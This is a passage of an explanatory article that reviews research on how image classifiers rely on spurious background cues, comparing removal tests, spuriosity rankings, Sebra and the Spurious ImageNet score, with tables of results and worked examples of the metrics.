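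They tested five models: ConvNeXt-Base, ResNet-50, the transformers Hiera and MViTv2, and CoAtNet, which combines convolution with attention. Hiera was pretrained without labels, as a masked autoencoder. The table shows accuracy for three of the models at the smallest and largest sizes.

| Model and its accuracy on ordinary photographs | Object width | Own background, centre | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
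|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base (85.86%) | 56 pixels | 59.62% | 20.15% | 14.98% |
| | 112 pixels | 79.82% | 67.43% | 60.92% |
| ResNet-50 (80.20%) | 56 pixels | 45.79% | 11.83% | 6.78% |
| | 112 pixels | 72.43% | 55.85% | 55.62% |
| Hiera (84.48%) | 56 pixels | 49.45% | 4.61% | 1.31% |
| | 112 pixels | 74.07% | 47.26% | 37.82% |

Shrinking the object lowers accuracy even on its own background, because small objects are harder to see, so the effect of the background is the difference between the own-background and random-background columns. For ConvNeXt-Base with the object in the centre, switching to a random background lowers accuracy by 39 points at the smallest size but only 12 at the largest. Position matters less than size, and for ResNet-50, moving a large object from the centre of a random background to the corner makes almost no difference.

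In a harder version, Fatima and colleagues chose backgrounds from classes that ConvNeXt-Base could often identify with the object erased. These included snorkel and volleyball, which are also in Hard ImageNet, even though the two studies used different networks and different ways of removing objects. The pasted objects came from classes with uninformative backgrounds, mostly dog breeds. With the largest squares in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base scored 79.8% on the objects' own backgrounds and 17.0% on the misleading ones.

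These pictures don't have one clear subject, however. When a small square containing a dog is pasted onto a volleyball court, the picture shows both the dog and the court, but the test counts only "dog" as correct. Some backgrounds may also still contain an object that the original annotators didn't mark. The low scores show that the scene can affect a model's prediction more than a small object does, but naming the scene is sometimes a reasonable answer.

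The same test provides some evidence on whether heavy augmentation increases reliance on backgrounds, which researchers had suspected was true of DeiT. Fatima and colleagues compared a plain ResNet-50 with one trained on heavily altered photographs. Augmentation raised ordinary accuracy from 76.13% to 80.33%, but lowered accuracy for large objects in the corner of a random background from 46.57% to 36.40%. For every object size and both positions, the augmented network lost more accuracy than the plain one when the background changed.

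One of the alterations suggests a narrower explanation. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another and divides the label between the two classes in proportion to area. A network trained this way learns to assign a quarter of the label to a pasted rectangle that covers a quarter of the picture. It may therefore favour the background in this test without relying more on backgrounds in ordinary photographs.

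### How far retraining helps

Moayeri and colleagues also tried to reduce reliance on spurious cues by changing only the last layer of each network. One method, Singla and colleagues' Core Risk Minimization, adds noise to the background and penalizes sensitivity to anything outside the object. The other, deep feature reweighting, fits the last layer to photographs in which the spurious cues are absent as often as they are present. They selected these photographs from a ranking of the training photographs by cue strength, taking the top 100 and bottom 100 in each class.

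| Refitted network | Last layer | Whole photograph | Object in grey | Rectangle in grey | Neighbouring tile | RFS, σ = 0.25 | GradCAM IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | Ordinary | 96.79% | 84.22% | 80.48% | 81.15% | −0.19 | 20.90% |
| | Core Risk Minimization | 96.39% | 81.02% | 78.74% | 80.75% | 0.02 | 21.57% |
| | Reweighting | 96.66% | 81.28% | 77.01% | 77.94% | −0.20 | 21.63% |
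| | Both | 96.52% | 82.35% | 77.01% | 77.81% | −0.10 | 21.99% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 94.25% | 75.94% | 69.39% | 67.38% | −0.18 | 18.44% |
| | Core Risk Minimization | 92.91% | 76.20% | 69.12% | 68.32% | −0.08 | 20.43% |
| | Reweighting | 94.39% | 73.53% | 67.51% | 66.71% | −0.27 | 18.39% |
| | Both | 91.31% | 72.59% | 63.64% | 63.90% | −0.23 | 20.35% |

The results are weaker than Moayeri and colleagues suggest when they write that the methods considerably reduce reliance on spurious features and improve every measure. Accuracy without the object never falls by more than six points. The largest fall, for the ResNet-50 with both methods, comes with a three-point loss in accuracy on whole photographs. Reweighting alone makes RFS worse at this noise level. Core Risk Minimization raises the DeiT's RFS from −0.19 to 0.02, but training and testing again use the same kind of noise.

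Since only the last layer changed, the small effect could mean that the frozen features contain too little information about the objects. It could also mean that the ranked photographs do not separate the cue from the object well enough. If most of the "low-cue" photographs of skis still contain snow, training on them would do little to reduce the last layer's reliance on it.

Retraining the entire network helped more on Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. Fatima and colleagues grouped the combinations by difficulty, with the two smaller sizes on random backgrounds as the hard group. A ResNet-50 scored 16.54% on the hard group before retraining and 57.56% after ordinary retraining of all layers, with only 20% of the training images coming from the more difficult groups. Reweighting the last layer afterwards raised the score on the hard group by another 2.2 points but lowered it on the easy group by 2.4.

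When the training set contained every combination equally often, changing the background of the smallest central objects lowered the network's score by only 8 points, compared with 34 before retraining. But the training and test images used the same kind of pasted squares. The network may have learned to detect the square, which would not help it find a ski in a real photograph.

### Does the outline give the object away?

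A model may still recognize a greyed-out object from its outline. A grey shape on a skier's feet, for example, still looks like a ski. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also covered the whole rectangle around the object. Compared with painting only the object grey, this lowered accuracy by 3.7 points for the refitted DeiT, 6.6 for the refitted ResNet-50 and between 0.1 and 7 for the four other networks. So the outline explains some of the accuracy that remained after the object was painted grey, but most of that accuracy did not depend on it.

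In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) measured how much information the object and the background each contain. They trained separate classifiers on whole photographs, on objects without backgrounds, and on backgrounds without objects. All used ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network from 2023. They collected two new test sets for the 15 classes: 226 photographs with unusual surroundings, such as a volleyball on snow, and 99 with nearly plain backgrounds.

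| What the classifier trained on and saw | Original test photographs | Unusual surroundings | Plain backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 97.33% | 81.33% | 90.51% |
| Object only | 95.39% | 85.40% | 95.56% |
| Background with the object's outline | 95.01% | 78.94% | 67.88% |
| Background with the whole rectangle masked | 91.76% | 56.64% | 24.24% |

On the original photographs, hiding the outline lowers accuracy by only about three points, to 91.76%, because the scene is usually enough to identify the class. On plain backgrounds, where the scene is uninformative, the outline raises accuracy from 24.24% to 67.88%. When Janouskova and colleagues replaced the hand-drawn masks with sharper ones from segmentation software, the classifier that saw outlines improved from 95.01% to 97.84% on the original photographs. A test that removes the object but leaves its outline can therefore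 overstate how much a model relies on the background, especially if the masks are precise.

The object alone is also enough for a correct answer on 95.39% of the original photographs. Because either part is usually enough, a model that answers correctly without the object may still use it when it is there.

The photographs with unusual surroundings test more directly whether that reliance does harm. The whole-photograph classifier loses 16 points on them. But the object-only classifier, which sees no background, loses 10 points, so the objects in these photographs must also be harder to recognise. Perhaps six of the 16 points are due to the surroundings.

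### Does the scene make it a sensible guess?

Covering the outline does not resolve the broader objection that a classifier has to choose one of its classes, even when none is visible. "Snorkel" is the best available label for a picture of a person in goggles under water with a grey rectangle beside the mouth. Moayeri and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring confidence instead of accuracy, since a good model might at least become less sure. The average probability of the correct class also fell much less on Hard ImageNet than on RIVAL10. But if snorkels are likely in such scenes, high confidence may be justified too.

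Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue against treating every frequent combination of object and background as a harmful "spurious correlation". In their example, a bear's distinctive facial markings are partly hidden, and the vegetation helps to identify the species. On this view, the best model uses the surroundings when they are informative and ignores them when they are misleading. A removal test cannot distinguish such a model from one that always relies on the surroundings.

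Results for newer image-text models show that this matters in practice. In a 2024 study, Janouskova and colleagues had three such models classify the photographs zero-shot. SigLIP 2, released in 2025, is the same general kind of model as CLIP.

| Model | Original, whole | Original, object masked | Unusual surroundings, whole | Unusual surroundings, object masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 86.53% | 81.33% | 77.69% | 56.31% |
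| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 92.93% | 90.40% | 89.84% | 73.32% |
| SigLIP 2 | 95.33% | 93.47% | 96.22% | 85.10% |

SigLIP 2 is the only one of the three models that does not lose accuracy when the surroundings are unusual. A removal test would still rank it as the most dependent on the background, because it loses less than two points of accuracy when the object is masked out of the original photographs. CLIP ViT-B/32 loses more without the object and also does worst in unusual surroundings. The masks leave the object's outline, which SigLIP 2 may be better at using, and the software that located the objects may have missed some. Even so, high accuracy after removal does not predict failure in unfamiliar settings.

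The removal test is fairer when the model can answer that the object isn't there. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) ran such a test by asking multimodal language models whether a given object was in the picture. They removed the object from Hard ImageNet photographs by dropping its patches before the model processed the image. In photographs with a strong spurious cue, Qwen2-VL still answered "yes" 50.2% of the time, LLaVA-1.6 45.7% and Llama-3.2 31.5%. When the cue was weak or absent, the rates were 37.2%, 34.6% and 20.4%. The models answered "yes" to fully black images at most 6.6% of the time.

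These answers are clear errors, since the models could have correctly answered "no". But the cue accounts for only 11 to 13 points of them. The rest may come from other parts of the scene, traces of the object at the edges of the missing patches, or the models' unfamiliarity with incomplete pictures.

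## Spuriosity rankings: 89 models tested on unaltered photographs

Noise, grey paint and missing patches all produce pictures unlike those a model has trained on. *Spuriosity Rankings*, by Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, avoids this problem by using unaltered photographs. ImageNet already contains many otters in water and a few on snow or grass, so the paper sorts the photographs of each class by how strongly its spurious features appear and compares a model's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. The results for 89 models agree with those of the noise tests for adversarially trained networks but contradict them for CLIP.

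### Sorting otters by water

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues sort the photographs without new labels. They reuse Salient ImageNet's 630 spurious labels, which cover 357 classes, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 whose neurons the labels describe. If a neuron responds to water, its activation roughly measures how much water a photograph shows.

Some neurons have higher activations than others in general, so the activations need a common scale. The spuriosity of a photograph x from class i is

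spuriosity(x) = (1/|S(i)|) × Σ over j in S(i) of (rⱼ(x) − μᵢⱼ) / σᵢⱼ

Here S(i) is the set of neurons that workers marked as spurious for class i, |S(i)| is its size, and rⱼ(x) is the activation of neuron j on image x. μᵢⱼ and σᵢⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class. Suppose a neuron that responds to water has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 over all otter photographs. An otter photograph with an activation of 3 scores (3 − 2)/0.5 = 2, and one with an activation of 1.5 scores −1. If a class has several spurious neurons, an image's spuriosity is the average of its scores on them.

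Spuriosity is therefore relative to the class. A score of zero means that an otter photograph has a typical amount of water for its class, not that it has none. If nearly every photograph of a class contains the cue, even the lowest-ranked ones may show some of it.

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues checked the rankings only by eye, arguing that the strength of a cue is a matter of human judgement. The two ends of the ranking differed more clearly among the training photographs than among the validation ones, because each class has about 25 times as many training photographs.

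### The spurious gap

For each class, the spurious gap is a model's accuracy on the ten validation photographs with the highest spuriosity minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest. If a model recognises nine of the ten otters with the most water and six of the ten with the least, its gap for otter is 30 points. A model's overall gap is the average over the 357 classes, including the 15 that had to be left out of the ranking of 42 models because they have no core features. The models had not trained on the validation photographs, whereas most had trained on the pictures used in the noise tests on Salient ImageNet.

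The 89 models include convolutional networks, transformers, and networks that mix information between patches without convolution or attention. Some were trained with labels and others without. Some had adversarial training, and some were CLIP models. All did worse on the low-spuriosity photographs, with overall gaps of about 10 to 30 points.

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues report that the variance of the gap was 3.1 times as large across classes as across models, which makes the standard deviation about 1.8 times as large. Models depended heavily on books to recognise a bookcase, on sand for a fiddler crab, and on a white collar and tie for a suit.

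Chance inflates the differences between classes, because each class has only 20 test photographs. Suppose models recognise 70% of a class's photographs, all agree on which ones, and make no use of the cue. Two groups of ten would typically differ in accuracy by about 20 points, since √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/10) ≈ 0.2. Averaging over 89 models does not remove this error, because they all see the same photographs. Real models agree only partly, so the actual error is smaller. It has little effect on a model's overall gap, because it mostly cancels out over 357 classes. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues found their results stable when they changed the size of the groups, but ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so neither group can exceed 25.

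High- and low-spuriosity photographs can also differ in more than the spurious feature. For the lighter class, that feature is a flame in the dark, but the lighters are also much easier to see in the low-spuriosity photographs. The clearer view may make up for the missing flame, so a model seems to depend on the flame less than it does.

### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on high-spuriosity photographs are usually more accurate on low-spuriosity ones too. To allow for this, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues adapted a measure called effective robustness, which Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. It compares a model's accuracy on unfamiliar photographs with the accuracy one would expect from its results on familiar ones. In the spuriosity test, the high-spuriosity photographs play the part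 of the familiar ones. A straight line β, fitted to the results of many models, gives the expected accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy on low-spuriosity photographs − β(accuracy on high-spuriosity photographs)

Suppose that models with 80% accuracy on high-spuriosity photographs usually reach 62% on low-spuriosity ones. A model that scores 80% on the first set and 68% on the second has an effective robustness of 6 points. Its accuracy still drops 12 points without the cues, so a positive score means only that a model loses less accuracy than expected.

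Zero-shot CLIP models had the highest effective robustness and adversarially trained ResNets the lowest. Most other models were close to the line. In the introduction to the final version of the paper, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues give the opposite order and call CLIP the most biased. This appears to be a mistake, because their plot of all 89 models shows zero-shot CLIP above the line and adversarially trained networks below it, and the appendix lists the scores in the same order. In an earlier version of the introduction, they call CLIP the least biased.

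The result for adversarial training could be partly circular, since an adversarially trained ResNet-50 produced the ranking. It may pick out cues that such networks especially depend on. But Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found the same weakness in tests that do not use this ranking. One was ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects that workers took in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Adversarially trained networks lost a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy on it than ordinary networks did. They had no such disadvantage on ImageNet-C, where blur, noise and similar damage affect the object and the background equally.

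ObjectNet changes the viewpoint as well as the background, so it does not isolate reliance on backgrounds. Waterbirds tests this reliance more directly, with land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi froze 20 adversarially trained networks and fitted a new last layer for each to these pictures. All ten networks trained with a limit on the overall size of the change to an image lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than an ordinary network did, as did six of the ten trained with a limit on the change to each pixel value.

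### Why CLIP does well here and badly under noise

The zero-shot CLIP transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity of the 42 models in the noise test by Singla and colleagues. Both results can be true, because a model can recognize an otter on grass and still do badly when noise covers the water.

One possible reason is that a model may use whichever evidence is available. A model that can recognise an otter from either the animal or the water will recognise an otter on grass from the animal, so its spurious gap will be small. When noise is added to the animal, the model will answer correctly from the water, which raises its spurious accuracy and lowers its relative core sensitivity. This flexibility therefore improves its result on the natural test but looks like reliance on the surroundings in the noise test.

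This cannot be the whole explanation, because noise on a single cue, such as the wires in front of cougars, also greatly reduces CLIP's accuracy. The noise itself may disturb CLIP more than the loss of the cue does, since a patch of random noise, unlike grass, is not an ordinary background. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues argue that noise tests cannot fairly compare very different models for this reason, especially since some newer transformers were trained with noise. They also found that the scores depended too much on the strength and type of noise.

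The spuriosity test may in turn favour CLIP, because all the test's photographs come from ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a dataset of images with text. It measured how far their accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the same classes as ImageNet, exceeded what their accuracy on more familiar photographs predicted. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the prediction was based on ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models did when it was based on accuracy on YFCC photographs. A model usually does worse on photographs that don't match its training data, so using them for the prediction lowers the expected accuracy and makes the model's result on the new test set look better.

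Shi and colleagues therefore predicted accuracy from both sets of familiar photographs at once. They used a logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy p, on which the relationship is closer to a straight line:

logit(expected accuracy) = w₁ logit(a₁) + w₂ logit(a₂) + b

Here a₁ and a₂ are a model's accuracies on the two familiar sets, and w₁, w₂ and b are fitted to many models' results. Average effective robustness over four test sets fell from 5.96 points to zero for CLIP models trained on LAION, another dataset of images with text, and from 2.59 to 0.77 for YFCC models. The method requires knowing what each model trained on, so it does not apply directly to OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are private.

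Shi and colleagues did not test spuriosity rankings, but the same problem could arise there. An otter in water is typical of the photographs the ImageNet models learned from, but CLIP learned from other photographs and may depend on other cues. Comparing the two ends of the ranking would not reveal those cues, because every cue in the ranking comes from a network trained on ImageNet. It is therefore safest to conclude only that zero-shot CLIP depends less than other models on the cues such a network learns. It may not depend less on spurious features in general.

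### Training data or training method?

Models tended to have large gaps in the same classes. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues compared the class-by-class gaps of every pair of models and found an average correlation of 0.69. They call this figure r² in one passage but r in the plot's caption. If it is r, one model's gaps typically account for about 48% of the variance in another's.

They found a similar correlation in an experiment with altered photographs. It compared a ResNet-50 with a DeiT-Small on all 5,000 labelled pairs of class and neuron, using the 65 photographs that activated each neuron most. Each alteration removed one type of information from the region where the neuron responds:

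- Painting it grey removed colour. Both models needed the colour of the body to recognise a European green lizard.
- Blurring it removed texture. When the blur covered the keyboard and desk in photographs of desktop computers, accuracy rose.
- Cutting it into patches and rotating each one broke up shapes. With the books rotated, a model classified a bookcase as a tobacco shop.

The accuracy changes in the two networks had a correlation of 0.724. The changes differed most for rotated patches, which often had almost no effect on the transformer.

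Moayeri, Wang and colleagues infer that a model's reliance on spurious features depends much more on its training data than on its training method. Nearly all the models learned from ImageNet, so the comparison supports the claim that the method matters little, but it can't show how much the data matters. The correlation of 0.69 may also overstate how much the models share the same reliance, because all were tested on the same 20 photographs per class. If one of the ten otter photographs with the least water is blurred, most models will misclassify it, whether or not they rely on water.

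Adversarial training is a clear exception to the inference. It uses the same photographs and network design, but it produced the lowest effective robustness of any group.

CLIP provides better evidence for the role of data. Zero-shot CLIP models had the weakest correlations with the other models, though they differ in both data and method. Replacing the class names with a last layer fitted to ImageNet considerably reduced CLIP's effective robustness, even though its image features had not changed. Part of CLIP's advantage therefore comes from not having learned from ImageNet photographs how to weigh those features. This comparison also changes both data and method, since it replaces class names with labelled examples.

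Other researchers have separated the two factors more carefully. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, ruled out training set size, the use of language and the contrastive training objective as explanations for most of CLIP's robustness. Switching the training data from captioned ImageNet photographs to YFCC changed robustness substantially. Taori and colleagues found that the main models with high effective robustness had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, but that some models trained on more data gained no effective robustness. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* still treated the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question in 2023.

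These studies measure accuracy on new collections of photographs, not reliance on particular cues, so they support the inference only indirectly. Shi and colleagues also dispute that zero-shot CLIP has an advantage to explain, although their results again show that the comparison depends heavily on the training data.

### When the cue belongs to another class

In 56 of the 357 classes (15.7%), the average gap was negative, meaning that models did better without the cue. The most negative gap was −54.2 points, for car wheel. Its spurious feature is the body of the car, and when the body is prominent, models tend to classify the photograph as a type of car instead.

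The last layer's weights explain how this can happen. Suppose a neuron that responds to car bodies has a weight of 0.5 for car wheel, the correct answer, and 1 for sports car. If its activation rises from 1 to 4, the score for car wheel rises by 1.5 and the score for sports car by 3. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues call this spurious feature collision. They also found negative gaps for desk (where the cue is computer equipment), meatloaf (a plate or container) and spider web (often a spider).

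Some of these errors come from the labels. If a picture labelled "car wheel" shows an entire sports car, the answer "sports car" is counted as wrong. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues therefore use negative gaps to look for photographs that may be mislabelled. They also crop photographs to the part that most strongly activates the core neurons, plus a margin, which removes much of the competing object. The crop depends on the neural activation maps. Workers had checked these maps only for the 20% of each class's photographs that activate a neuron most strongly.

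Because negative gaps offset positive ones, a model can have a small overall gap and still rely heavily on spurious features. For example, a model with a gap of 30 points in one class and −30 in another has an average gap of zero, even though the cues strongly affect its answers in both. Some of the 56 negative gaps may be due to chance, since the groups are small, but the one for car wheel probably isn't, because it is large and has an obvious cause.

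The spurious gap counts the photographs of a class that a model misses. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues also studied the opposite error, where a network assigns a photograph to a class it doesn't belong to. Singla and colleagues had compared correct and wrong predictions. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues extended this comparison to photographs from outside ImageNet, and counted a feature as reliable if it was stronger when the prediction was correct. Keyboards, for example, were unreliable for the class computer mouse in ObjectNet, where the adversarially trained network classified a banana beside a keyboard as a mouse.

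Core features were usually more reliable than spurious ones. Among the ImageNet classes where only one of the two types was reliable, it was the spurious type in 17%. The share rose to 28.6% on ImageNet-R, which shows objects as drawings, toys and other renditions. Its lawn mowers, for example, are plastic toys that lack the usual core features but still stand on grass.

### Training on low-spuriosity photographs

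Moayeri, Wang and colleagues used the same ranking to select training photographs. They froze a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-Small, then trained new last layers on 100 photographs per class, taken from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking or chosen at random.

The layers trained on the lowest-ranked photographs were about equally accurate at every level of spuriosity. They were more accurate than the others on photographs with few cues but less accurate on ImageNet as a whole. Training on the highest-ranked photographs had the opposite effect, making the layers much worse at recognising objects without their usual cues.

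Moayeri, Wang and colleagues also tested the layers on ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. The layers trained on low-spuriosity photographs had the highest effective robustness. Effective robustness rises if accuracy falls on ImageNet and stays the same elsewhere, and the researchers say that accuracy did not drop on these three sets, so these layers did not necessarily recognise more of the drawings.

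A common alternative is to retrain a model on the photographs it gets wrong, since many of these should lack the usual cues. When *Spuriosity Rankings* compared the two methods, this one closed the gap much less and reduced overall accuracy far more. The paper suggests that many of the errors had other causes, such as wrong labels, which would make those photographs poor training material.

The success of low-spuriosity tuning depends partly on how one measures it. The same network ranks the training and test photographs, so the new layer learns from exactly the type of picture used to test it. On Hard ImageNet, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi used the same ranking to balance high- and low-spuriosity training photographs, but the retrained models still usually predicted the missing object.

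### A ranking made by one network

All the rankings depend on five neurons per class in one adversarially trained ResNet-50. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that nearly all models will find the strongest predictive patterns, because those patterns exist in the data. They cite the correlation of 0.69 between models as support. But that correlation only measures how similarly models respond to the cues this network found, so it cannot show whether they share cues that the network missed, such as the feeder that Neuhaus and colleagues found for hummingbirds. If a model relies on the feeder, photographs with and without one may be spread throughout the ranking, and the spurious gap will not reveal that reliance.

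Moayeri, Wang and colleagues suggest an alternative that doesn't use these neurons. A user could list possible cues, such as "water", and have CLIP sort the photographs by their similarity to each phrase. If a model were equally accurate on the most and least similar photographs, the user could discard that cue and try another. Someone still has to think of the cues, which the use of neurons was meant to avoid.

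Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Sebra*, rank photographs without human labels for features or a list of cues. Their method assumes that photographs with strong spurious cues are easier to learn. In their example, a network first separates cows from camels by grass and desert, then by daylight and darkness, and only then by the animals themselves. In ordinary training, these stages overlap. *Sebra* separates them by repeating three steps:

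1. It calculates p, the probability that the network gives to the correct class, for each remaining photograph.
2. It ranks the photographs for which p exceeds a threshold and removes them from training.
3. It trains on the others, with weights of p^(1/β), so that the easiest of them count most. The constant β controls how strongly the weights favour them.

Photographs are ranked from most to least spurious in the order they leave the training set. Kappiyath and colleagues tested this ranking method on two datasets with known cues. UrbanCars contains artificial pictures of cars with misleading backgrounds and accompanying objects. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise smiling, and the misleading cues were age and gender. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a ranking matches the known order and about 0 if it is random.

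| Ranking method | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Order of learning in ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Spuriosity rankings | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Sebra* | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Most of the improvement came from removing the learned photographs. On UrbanCars, this raised tau from 0.12 to 0.79, and adding the weights raised it further to 0.85.

Kappiyath and colleagues suggest that spuriosity rankings do worse because different neurons respond to different background features, such as sky, terrain and lighting, so using only a few neurons misses some of these features. This could also happen on ImageNet, but the scores do not measure how accurate the rankings are there. The known order in both datasets has only four levels, depending on which of two cues match the label, and ImageNet has no known order.

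*Sebra* assumes that photographs that are hard to learn lack the usual cue, but a photograph can contain the cue and still be hard to learn because it is blurred, mislabelled or taken from an odd angle. The assumption is also doubtful for classes with negative gaps. A car wheel is harder to classify when the car body is prominent, so *Sebra* would probably rank such photographs among the least spurious. The ranking also does not name any cues, so a person still has to look at the photographs to work out what they are sorted by.

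Kappiyath and colleagues used their rankings to train networks rather than compare existing ones. On ImageNet-9, their network was 3.15 percentage points less accurate with random backgrounds than with backgrounds from the same class. For an ordinary network, the gap was 5.53 points. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, their network's accuracy was 74.89%, slightly below the ordinary network's 76.13%.

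## Spurious ImageNet: photographs that show the cue but not the object

The spurious gap shows whether a model misses otters on land, but not whether it would label empty water "otter". Neuhaus and colleagues tested for the second error with Spurious ImageNet, a set of 7,500 real photographs. It has 75 photographs for each of 100 ImageNet classes, and each one shows a cue for the class but not the object itself, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird.

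They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough by itself to make a classifier choose the class. Noise tests cannot establish this, because the object stays in the picture. A harmful feature can cause two types of error:

- In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier applies the class to pictures of the cue alone, such as an empty feeder. ImageNet's own test photographs rarely reveal this, because feeders appear in them together with hummingbirds.
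- With a *spurious shared feature*, two classes have the same cue, but it is more common in one of them. Water jets appear more often with fireboats than with fountains, so classifiers label many fountains as fireboats.

One cue can do both. Classifiers also answered "hummingbird" for bees on a feeder, although bee is an ImageNet class.

### Splitting a class score into components

Salient ImageNet ranks single neurons by their average contribution to a class score, so a cue that matters in only some photographs can rank low. Suppose a feeder adds 6 to the hummingbird score in 15% of the training photographs and nothing in the rest. Its average contribution is 0.9, so it ranks below a pattern that adds 2 in every photograph. Neuhaus and colleagues instead use principal component analysis to look for what varies most within a class.

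For class i, neuron j contributes wᵢⱼrⱼ(x) to the score of photograph x. Let ψ(x) be the list of all these contributions and ψ̄ its average over the training photographs of the class. The analysis finds directions v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The first is the combination of neurons along which the photographs differ most, the next is the one along which they differ most after that, and so on. Component l contributes

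αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × ((ψ(x) − ψ̄) · vₗ)

and the class score is exactly

zᵢ(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + αₙ(x) + constant

In an invented example, a network has two neurons, whose contributions for one photograph exceed the class average by 3 and 4. If v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and the entries of v₁ add up to 1.4, so α₁ = 5 × 1.4 = 7. The other direction, (0.8, −0.6), gives α₂ = 0. The total is 7, the same as 3 + 4. The analysis only regroups the score, so one term can represent "feeder" even if many neurons respond to feeders.

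The method has the opposite weakness to ranking by averages. A cue that is equally strong in every photograph of a class has no variance, so no component will represent it.

### From 10,000 components to 322 cues

The components come from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but not the one used for Salient ImageNet. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the highest variance. For each component, they changed a plain grey image in 200 steps to raise αₗ as far as possible within a fixed limit. They kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class, since those are the most likely to be harmful.

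A machine learning researcher then looked at all 10,000 components, which took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours. For each one, the researcher saw the generated image, the five training photographs with the highest αₗ, and GradCAM heatmaps for all six. A component counted as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, the five photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. This produced 337 candidates. A second person checked them and rejected 15, leaving 322 cues in 230 classes. The second person checked only the candidates, so any cues the first person overlooked were left out.

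Salient ImageNet has about twice as many spurious features, but its criteria were looser. In a 2022 version of their paper, which reported 319 cues, Neuhaus and colleagues counted 129 classes in which both methods found a spurious feature, 101 in which only their own method did, and 228 in which only Salient ImageNet's neuron labels did.

For a more direct comparison, they also computed components for Salient ImageNet's own network. The network's top neurons often duplicate each other. For badger, three of the five respond most to the same five photographs. For groom, four neurons respond to nearly identical photographs, yet workers labeled three of them spurious and one core, by votes of 3–2 or 4–1. The components for groom separate the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees. Components overlap much less often, though two pairs do for lumbermill.

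### Finding feeders without hummingbirds

The photographs come from OpenImages, a collection of about 9 million. Neuhaus and colleagues chose one cue for each of the 100 classes and kept the photographs that at least two of four classifiers assigned to the class. The classifiers were the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and three ordinary convolutional networks (a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B). They sorted the remaining photographs by αₗ, with the strongest cue first. Two people then went through them until they had 75 per class that both agreed showed the cue but not the object.

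Other cues in the set include graffiti for freight car, US flags for flagpole, houses and canals for gondola, storefronts for bookshop and handwriting for quill. Salient ImageNet has no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes.

No one has to outline an object or corrupt a region, so the test avoids blurred masks and artificial-looking pictures. But it measures only false alarms. A model that labels an empty feeder "hummingbird" may still recognise every hummingbird in a forest.

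### The spurious score

Neuhaus and colleagues compare probabilities rather than counting wrong answers, which would be the simplest measure. For each class, they take the probability a model assigns to that class for each of ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of the object and each of the 75 photographs that show only the cue. The spurious score is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the share of all pairs, with one photograph from each set, in which the photograph of the object gets the higher probability. Ties count as half.

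Suppose a model gives these invented probabilities for "hummingbird":

| | Feeder only: 0.7 | Feeder only: 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird: 0.9 | higher | higher |
| Hummingbird: 0.6 | lower | higher |
| Hummingbird: 0.3 | lower | higher |

The true photograph gets the higher probability in four of the six pairs, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. A real class has 50 × 75 = 3,750 pairs. A score of 1 means every true photograph gets a higher probability than every cue-only one, and 0.5 means the model does no better than chance at telling them apart. A model's overall score is the mean over the 100 classes.

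A model can score high and still misclassify the cue-only photographs. If it gives every real hummingbird 0.95 and every empty feeder 0.8, it scores a perfect 1, although it answers "hummingbird" every time. A large ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21k scores 0.93 for quill but still answers "quill" for most photographs of handwriting. Neuhaus and colleagues report the share as 71% in one place and 76% in another, while their list of individual predictions has "quill" first for 62 of the 75 photographs, or 83%. They also report a score of 0.69 for hockey puck, with every cue-only photograph classified as a puck, and conclude that the network never learned the object.

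The score also depends on the photographs that do show the object. A model that gives many photographs of hummingbirds a low hummingbird probability will score worse, even if feeders affect it no more than they affect other models.

### Training on more than ImageNet-1k

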